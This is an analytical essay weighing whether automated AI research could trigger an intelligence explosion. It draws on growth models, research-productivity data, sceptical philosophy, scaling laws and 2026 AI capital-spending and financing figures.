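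Each round of improvement also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time, and proves that a true infinity requires it to shrink toward zero, as it does in Yudkowsky's example. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but training a leading model can take three months or more, and developing a new way of making chips takes decades. Generation times probably cannot shrink forever, so the most plausible course is exponential growth at human speed, then a period of acceleration, then much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

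*The Singularity Has a Distribution* keeps the ratio r from Chan and colleagues' average but adds a fixed three-month delay between an improvement and its use. With this delay, software quality stays finite at every date, but in the long run its number of digits doubles about every six months.

### An uncertain date and a late warning

The growth equation gives a single date because it treats progress as smooth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* instead models progress as separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as A rises. The threshold for an explosion is still r = 1, so chance affects when one happens but not whether it does. The spread of dates depends on how large the improvements are.

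The paper also estimates how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, with a 5% error rate. The observer is assumed to know exactly how often improvements arrived at the start and how quickly they would speed up in an explosion. The table uses Chan and colleagues' exponents and gives all times in months.

| Gain from each improvement | When A becomes infinite (90% range) | Average time until detection | Average time left |
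|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer gets most of a year's warning if progress comes from many small improvements, but the warning arrives near the end if progress comes from a few breakthroughs. Real observers would probably do worse unless they had other evidence from inside the companies, because they know neither the starting rate nor the expected acceleration, and they see model releases and benchmark scores instead of individual ideas. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

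Uncertainty about r widens the range of possible dates much more than chance does. Using a range for r that matches one of the published intervals, the paper calculates a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for an explosion after full automation is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because the explosion takes so long to arrive when r is barely above 1.

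### One project or a whole economy

None of these models specifies who would own the artificial researchers. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for several weeks in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or less. Hanson replied that large gains in ability come from a whole economy, in which many firms make small improvements and sell, share or copy them. He argued that a project that didn't share its discoveries would have to do without most of the discoveries made by others.

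Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team built tools to improve its own work, including early forms of hypertext and shared editing, and hoped that each set of tools would make the next easier to build. The tools eventually spread through the computer industry, but they never gave the team a commanding lead. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had not improved the most important part of the process, the engineers' brains. A better mouse helps only a little with designing the next mouse, he argued, but an AI that improved its own thinking would be improving that most important part.

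AI has since developed more as Hanson described. Several companies compete at the frontier, and they depend on chips and data from many others. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are only about four months behind the best private ones. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens after machines take over the research. If progress then became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Hanson's reply would still hold if ideas also leaked, or rivals rediscovered them, ten times as fast.

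Cunningham and colleagues show how the wider economy could strengthen the loop, no matter who is ahead. In their model, revenue pays for more chips and data, and the strength of these economic loops adds to that of the research loop. For example, a research loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own, but economic loops worth another 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1, above the threshold of 1. In that case, money would still matter after the handover, and the acceleration could go no faster than companies could build factories and data centers.

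The economic loops also depend on AI improving at work that customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in narrow skills whose results are easy to check, such as writing code, proving theorems and tuning algorithms. Even there, AI might speed up one part of model training only until it reached a limit. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, research can at most double its speed.

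## The view that progress gets harder faster than effort grows

Whether automated research would lead to an explosion depends largely on how fast ideas get harder to find, which the exponent b measures in the research growth equation. Sceptics can draw on decades of evidence, because spending on research was rising long before AI could do any research. In most fields that economists have checked, the extra effort only kept progress at roughly its old rate.

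### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated research productivity by dividing the speed of progress in a field by the research effort behind it. For chips and crops, they measured speed as the percentage growth rate of transistor counts or harvests per acre. They usually measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Under this measure, less talented recruits count for less because they earn less, and a dollar spent on equipment counts the same as one spent on salaries.

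The most famous result is for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to keep this up grew 18-fold, or more than 18-fold in the 2020 journal version. Other ways of totaling industry spending give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel was still a tiny part of the industry in 1971. The calculation assumes a steady rate of doubling, and any slowdown would mean that research productivity fell further.

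| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybeans (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
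| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The pattern has exceptions. Research on cotton became more productive if the count includes pesticides and other crop protection. Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s, but then the gain from each clinical trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. The medical figures are rougher than those for chips because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of published trials. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund also found falling research productivity outside the United States.

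This view is the most direct objection to the argument from money and talent, because the chip industry got plenty of both. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years even as research effort grew to 18 times its earlier level. If research productivity had stayed constant, progress would have become 18 times as fast, and the counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

The extra money and talent still led to much more progress, though the pace did not accelerate. According to the equation that Bloom and colleagues use, if research had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold, and each doubling would by then have taken eight years.

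Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note from an American economics think tank, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips held about 32 million times as many transistors in the same area, and the next doubling added as many again. The note argues that it is unsurprising for this doubling to take 25 times as many researchers as an early one did. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. This is the right question for the singularity, since an explosion has to be at least exponential.

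Their estimates also show that the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown more slowly in chips than in the other fields studied. Each doubling of transistor counts needed only about 15% more research effort than the last, while each doubling of productivity across the US economy needed more than ten times as much effort as the last. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because the doublings came so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips made the falling returns worth accepting.

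### The complexity brake and Huebner's count

In their 2011 *MIT Technology Review* essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves suggested one reason why progress gets harder. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge and the more complicated theories they need to go further, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake." They thought software with human-level intelligence would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that neuroscience was not advancing fast enough to provide one by 2045.

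Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome fits into about 50 million bytes after compression. But the genome's length is a poor guide to how hard the brain is to understand. Research by the economist Benjamin Jones also supports the general idea that progress gets harder over time. He found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, and argued that people have to learn more before they can add anything new.

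But Allen and Greaves were wrong about the route to capable AI. They expected it to depend on the science of human thought. Instead, developers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and got systems that can prove famous theorems, although nobody has a full theory of how people think. The brake may still slow particular sciences.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, went further in 2005 and argued that innovation per person had peaked in 1873. He took about 7,200 important developments from a published history of science and technology and divided the yearly number by the world's population. By this measure, innovation had fallen to about seven developments per billion people a year, the same rate as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. He also found that US patents per head had peaked in 1915.

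Dividing by population produces much of this decline. In 1600 the world had about half a billion people, so seven per billion meant three or four important developments a year. In 2005, with 6.5 billion people, the same rate meant about 45. Total progress was therefore more than ten times as fast, even though most of the people Huebner counted did no research. His list also depends on what historians consider important, and they may need decades to recognize recent work.

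The patent counts have a different weakness, because they depend on patent law and on how companies use it. By the late 2010s Americans were receiving more patents per head than in 1915, but neither this rise nor the earlier fall proves that invention itself had recovered or declined. Bloom and colleagues provide much better evidence, because they compare progress with the effort that went into it.

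### Thorstad's five doubts

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the fullest philosophical statement of the sceptical case. Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines might come near the human level. He directs nearly all his criticism at the assumptions about growth.

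Thorstad's opening argument is that the growth the hypothesis requires is so unusual that people should give it a low probability until someone produces very good evidence. In one model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for example, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version of the same title, a weaker claim that is easier to defend. How extraordinary the hypothesis is also depends on which growth rate it needs. Thorstad thinks a doubling every two years is too slow for an explosion, but it would still multiply intelligence a thousandfold in 20 years.

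Thorstad's next doubt concerns the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Machines might escape part of the problem because they can hold far more knowledge in memory than people can. But he argues that discoveries get harder to make no matter who does the research, and that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

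Thorstad also argues that self-improvement will slow unless every major bottleneck is eased. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. He may well be right, but research that ran ten times as fast would already be a historic change. Bottlenecks can also be less rigid than in this example. A commenter on Harris (2024), *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, points out that developers who run short of data can design algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more.

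Physical limits are harder to work around. Denser chips produce more heat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad argues that any route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles like these. That is surely right, but these obstacles limit how far the growth can go, and they would stop an explosion from starting only if they were already close. The limits on transistor size also don't apply to better software.

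### What ten times the computing power buys

Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which he thinks few people would believe.

His evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which collects decades of records from two games and three practical fields. In all five, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce roughly linear improvement.

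| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of the variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | A third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Exploratory oil drilling at sea | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

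Weather forecasting shows how much more computing power progress can require. The computing power of the US weather agency grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. Its three-day temperature forecasts were off by an average of 5.8 degrees in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. The results for protein folding and oil are less reliable. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding reported enough detail to use, and the oil figures come from one company, BP, because Thompson and colleagues excluded three others whose data were thin or doubtful.

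Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four. A millionfold increase in computing power brings six such gains, which together improve the odds more than 4,000-fold. This is still less than proportional, but it looks very different from six equal steps. The practical fields use scales with a limit, since a forecast can't have less than zero error and a company can't strike oil in more than 100% of its wells. Progress on such scales has to flatten eventually, even if the methods keep getting better.

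Thompson and colleagues also mention a result that limits what can be concluded from their chess figures. A modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue reached it with vastly more computing power. Hardware and software improved together, so a close correlation with hardware does not show how much of the progress came from software. This limitation matters because the research loop in most recent models operates through software.

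### Thorstad against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad's doubts mean that defenders of an explosion need a strong argument for it, though they do not show that an explosion is impossible, and he does not claim that they do. He therefore examines two of the best-known arguments.

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single case from the early days of the field, and that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design the computer.

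Bostrom calculates the rate of AI progress by dividing the design effort going into AI by its "recalcitrance", or how much effort each further gain requires. He supposes that roughly constant effort has doubled machines' capacity every 18 months, which would mean that each unit of capacity became easier to add as the total grew. On that assumption, growth becomes hyperbolic once machines supply design effort in proportion to their own ability. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since research on chips grew 18-fold, and that a chip's capacity does not measure intelligence.

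The second objection is more damaging. Correcting only for the 18-fold rise in effort hardly changes Bostrom's conclusion, because transistor counts rose about 3 million-fold over the same period.

### Falling productivity and rising effort

Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made the general form of this reply in the discussion under Harris's summary. He argued that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get much harder to find, as long as AI can replace human workers and a richer economy can keep adding AI. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can offset them in a model by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. He added that his paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy. But Sevilla's point applies to both, because automated researchers might make research effort grow in proportion to the technology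 it produces, which it never did in the past.

Yudkowsky's 1996 example, in which computer programs design ever faster computers, shows how much this could matter. The table varies only how much harder each doubling is than the last, using the rates Bloom and colleagues found.

| How much work each doubling needs | First three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 2, 1 and 0.5 years | Infinite after 4 years |
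| 15% more, as with chips | 2, 1.1 and 0.7 years | Infinite after 4.7 years |
| 10.6 times as much, as in the whole US economy | 2, 11 and 56 years | Progress slows down |

If research productivity fell as fast as it has for chips, the best-known case, the explosion would therefore be delayed by only eight months, while the rate for the economy as a whole would prevent it. The threshold is the point at which each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates for AI software and found that each doubling takes about 1.5 times as much work as the last, which is below the threshold but much closer to it than the figure for chips.

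Sceptics can reasonably reply that the 18-fold increase in chip research includes laboratory equipment and materials as well as people's time, and faster thinking would not produce more equipment or materials. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes a similar argument about AI, that if the experiments behind better software keep needing as much computing power as before, models that count only thought overstate the case for an explosion. It also notes that these models can understate the case, because they leave out any chips that companies add.

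### A weaker hypothesis

*Rebooting the Singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought, responds to Thorstad and other recent critics by separating two forms of the hypothesis. The strong form involves the extreme growth that Thorstad attacks, and the weak form is a more modest claim about rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. The paper argues that the weak form is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This seems right, because a few years of very fast progress could produce dangerous systems even if growth then levelled off. But this reply concedes some ground, since many people who talk about the singularity mean the strong form.

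The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable" but presents it as credible that self-improvement could change AI's capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong form, using evidence on how quickly machine learning has improved and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate. Their model assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. Critics object that current models need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in accuracy, much as in Thompson and colleagues' data. They also object that a thousand copies of one system would share blind spots.

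The objection about accuracy doesn't apply to the model, because extra copies can work on different questions instead of answering the same one more accurately. The concern about blind spots is more serious. If a laboratory could copy its best engineer, each copy would be as good as the original, whereas hiring more people means accepting weaker applicants. The copies could also train in different specialities. But they would still start with the same habits of thought, and science often advances through disagreement between people who think differently. A few dozen copies would probably be worth almost as much as the same number of excellent recruits, but it is much less clear that this holds for a million.

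### Which objections survive the results of 2025 and 2026

Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that rose exponentially. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete in hours of human work, is now a reasonable candidate. It has grown almost sevenfold a year since 2023, while the computing power available for AI has grown at least threefold a year. In chess and weather forecasting, by contrast, performance has grown more slowly than computing power. But hours of human work are no more natural a scale than Elo points, and better algorithms account for part of the gain. The result weakens Thorstad's claim that performance always lags behind hardware, but it does not show that intelligence itself grows exponentially.

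The mathematical results are mixed evidence for the claim that ideas get harder to find. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted mathematicians since 1859, so more discoveries were within reach than they had thought. Yet nothing suggests that the remaining problems are easy. Todd estimates that the Millennium Prize problem OpenAI's models solved took them the equivalent of about a thousand years of human thought. The problem was still very hard, but AI had made that much thought practical. Defenders of an intelligence explosion expect the same to happen in AI research, though solving a theorem doesn't make the next AI model any better.

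AI's record so far fits Bloom and colleagues' objection well. Companies made the progress of 2025 and 2026 while rapidly increasing spending, staff and computing power, as the chip industry did for half a century. Fast progress under those conditions is not evidence that constant effort would have produced it. Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate of how much each improvement in AI speeds up further research was also below the level needed for progress to accelerate without more outside resources.

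The objections about bottlenecks and physical limits also still apply, and could become more important as AI takes over more of the research. More thinking helps a laboratory a great deal while thinking is scarce, but once AI makes it abundant, the laboratory still has to wait for things it can't copy, such as a three-month training run or a chip factory that takes years to build.

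## Whether money buys progress, and how long spending can grow

AI companies raised their spending, staff and computing power together, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress they bought. The clearest evidence comes from training language models, where researchers can measure both the compute used and how well the resulting model predicts text.

### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word, and researchers call its average error the loss. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the amount of compute. Under the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, some of the loss always remains because text is never perfectly predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the rest, provided the developer enlarges the model and its training data together. If the removable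 part starts at 100, it falls to 70, then 49, then 34 after a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

Broader tests show a similar pattern to loss, which does not directly measure usefulness. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model with ten times the training compute scores about 15 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This estimate may overstate the effect of compute, since the models that used more of it also tended to be newer and to have better methods.

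Developers have kept paying for these steps. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the difference comes from better chips, whose performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth in training compute.

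Some of that money paid for longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods. If current trends continue, the leading developers will reach that limit in about 2027. They would then need to add chips faster to maintain the same rate of growth.

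Bigger training runs do not explain why AI has recently improved faster. The best score on the index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Training compute grew at about the same rate throughout, and METR also found that compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

### How much came from better methods

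In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the compute that developers used grew by a factor of about ten million. Because the two gains multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where methods account for a little under 40% of the progress and compute for the rest.

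Cunningham and colleagues collect several newer estimates of how fast methods improve, some for the main stage of training and some for the whole process. The table compares each one with fivefold annual growth in compute.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), small models | 1.5-fold | 80% |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), leading models | 2.5-fold | 64% |
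| Ho and colleagues (2024), main stage | 3-fold | 59% |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025), whole process | 3.5-fold | 56% |
| Ho (2026), whole process | 10-fold | 41% |

In most of these estimates, compute accounted for more than half of the progress. But the table treats methods and compute as independent, and there is good evidence that they are not.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

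Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Until 2017 the best language models were usually LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. The transformer then replaced them, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments, it needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and data. Together, these changes make up 88% of the progress the researchers can account for, again on a logarithmic scale.

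The extrapolation is long, since the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers, while leading models by 2023 had hundreds of billions. If the result holds, though, much of what earlier studies counted as better methods would have helped little anyone who wasn't also buying more compute each year. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would then gain less than the historical record suggests.

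Money does not explain all of the progress. Google researchers trained the largest of the original transformer models in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The idea was cheap to test, and later spending multiplied its value. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because budgets were growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for other kinds of improvement and found some.

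### How fast spending is growing

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Most of the money goes to chips and data centers.

The companies can no longer easily pay for this out of their profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. According to LaC News24's Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, four of the biggest spenders plus Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also planned its first share sale in more than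 20 years.

Executives at these companies say they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald expects a total of about $1 trillion. That would be a rise of less than 40%, about half the recent rate. According to Huxiu's *科技巨头集体失血* (2026), Morgan Stanley forecasts that spending by five companies will rise from $805 billion to $1.116 trillion, which would be almost the same slowdown. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans a much larger rise, from $88 billion to $278 billion, while Oracle expects its spending to peak by its 2028 financial year and then fall, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*.

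So far, a shortage of equipment has probably held companies back more than a shortage of money. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. A data center that uses a gigawatt of power, enough for more than half a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that by June demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, though it warns that the two are hard to compare.

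Nvidia has gained most from the shortage. According to the news agency Xinhua, on 17 November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centers. Its net income was more than half its revenue. Buyers are evidently paying far more than the chips cost to make, so stronger competition could get them more compute for the same money.

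Finance becomes a harder limit once the leading AI developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total only tripled. If two companies started with 20% of the total between them and kept outgrowing it at that rate, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world's AI investment would have to more than double every year. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

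### Anthropic's prospectus

The prospectus Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public in November is the best available source on how a leading AI developer gets and spends its money. Press accounts of it differ widely, partly because reporters worked from successive versions.

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to its updated filing (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's estimates of the company's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first three months of the year, from $9 billion to $30 billion. By the third quarter, revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing on the blog thezvi. If that rate continues, revenue will still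 more than quadruple in a year.

Changes in the value of financing agreements accounted for $94.3 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the nine months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Investors had lent the company money that they could convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, it owed them more. Some headlines reported a loss of more than $100 billion, which is misleading because the business itself used little cash. By 30 June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

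The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company, and suppliers including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google led a separate $26 billion investment. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash at about $230 billion afterwards. Most outlets called the sale the largest ever. A News ranks it behind SpaceX's in June, but only because it counts the extra shares that SpaceX's bankers sold later and excludes the extra shares that Anthropic's bankers could still sell.

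Estimates of how much Anthropic has promised to spend on compute vary most of all. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* gives a figure of more than $500 billion, from a September draft. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in a later version, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $450 billion that covers only cloud computing agreements. The latest disclosed total is $895.4 billion, with payments running until 2045 and about $70 billion due within 12 months. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's compute spending in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

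Anthropic's revenue therefore comfortably covered its current compute bill, which is good evidence that progress can fund the next round of spending. The $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the next round depends on further growth. The company warns in its prospectus that its investments in compute "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance," and The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* quotes the line with some disbelief.

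According to Mowshowitz, the company also told investors that its core business plan is to use the compute for "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Buyers of its shares were partly paying for that attempt. The money loop and the research loop are therefore linked in at least one company's plans, though a prospectus is no evidence that the plan will work.

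Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 revenue from sales through large technology partners, several of which also supply it with compute. Some of these companies own Anthropic shares too. Huxiu reports that nearly $98 billion of Alphabet's second-quarter profit came from paper gains on stakes in companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX. These ties help spending grow while valuations rise, but a fall in valuations would hurt customers, suppliers and investors at the same time.

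### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much less enthusiastic in the autumn of 2026. The four biggest spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results in late October, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report. Alphabet fell by 13%. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, dropped 5.5% in a day, and an index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

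PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a Bank of America survey from November in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one large data center operator to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more. PYMNTS's own survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies found none who planned to cut their AI budgets, but it ran between May and July, before the shares fell.

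The fall has not yet cut off funding. Anthropic sold its shares during it, and about half of the institutions that asked for shares received none. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had used the company's expansion to argue that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The sale supports that argument, but it is weaker evidence about companies that investors like less.

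### What survived the telecoms crash

Some scholars compare the AI boom with earlier overinvestment in telecoms. In the late 1990s, American companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fiber, encouraged by claims that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and several builders went bankrupt. One of them, Global Crossing, had listed $22.4 billion of assets, but the Singaporean company ST Telemedia bought a controlling stake for $250 million.

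The crash ruined many investors and sharply cut spending on new equipment, but the fiber stayed in the ground. Its new owners had paid so little for it that they could sell capacity cheaply. Traffic kept growing, and online video later used much of the network. This fits Kurzweil's observation that internet use grew smoothly through the boom and the bust.

AI equipment would not last as long as optical fiber. Fiber can last for decades, and engineers can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. About 65% of Google's infrastructure spending is on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for about six years. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a dollar will buy 11 times as much performance after six years. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer, as would the knowledge of how to train good models.

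Another difference is that much of the fiber lay unused when the crash came, whereas AI companies are short of chips and the cost of renting them has been rising. That makes it less likely that the industry has already overbuilt, but customers may still not pay enough to cover spending of a trillion dollars a year.

### Ford's objection

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued in his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel* that automation would cut off the funding for a singularity before one could happen. Automating most routine jobs takes less advanced technology than a singularity does, so he expected it to happen first. Mass unemployment would then leave consumers with little to spend, and companies would have no reason to invest in the technology that a singularity still required.

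There is little sign of this so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one American worker in 800. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their firms over three years. But Ford's argument is about a later stage, so low unemployment today does not refute it. The survey also gives investors a more immediate reason to worry, because firms that see no gain may stop paying for AI.

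The weakness in the argument is that the lost wages go to someone else. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who costs $100 with AI that costs $20. The worker has $100 less to spend, but the firm has $80 more and the AI supplier has $20 more. Total spending need not fall if they invest the money in data centers, or if the firm cuts its prices and customers spend the savings on other things. It does fall if the owners save the money and nobody borrows it to invest. Governments could also tax part of the gain and pay it to people without work. Armies would want better AI even if consumers had little to spend.

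Ford's mechanism could still do damage if unemployment rose quickly. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and advertisers cut back when consumers do. A sudden loss of wages would therefore hit two of the largest investors in AI well before new industries or government payments could replace the lost income. The objection is a good reason to think an interruption is possible, but not that a singularity would always prevent itself.

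### What a fall in funding would stop

A severe fall in funding would first stop the increases in training compute that have driven much of the progress. Developers that depend on outside money would suffer most. Anthropic, with $230 billion in cash, could pay bills of $70 billion a year for more than three years without earning anything. Many existing orders would also go ahead, because Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements.

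Computing power would keep growing, though more slowly. If spending on chips stayed flat and performance per dollar still rose 49% a year, each year's new chips would add about 1.5 times as much capacity as the previous year's, instead of 2.5 times. If spending halved and then held steady, the capacity added each year would return to its old level in 1.7 years. Both calculations assume chipmakers could keep improving their products despite lower sales, which is doubtful after a deep crash.

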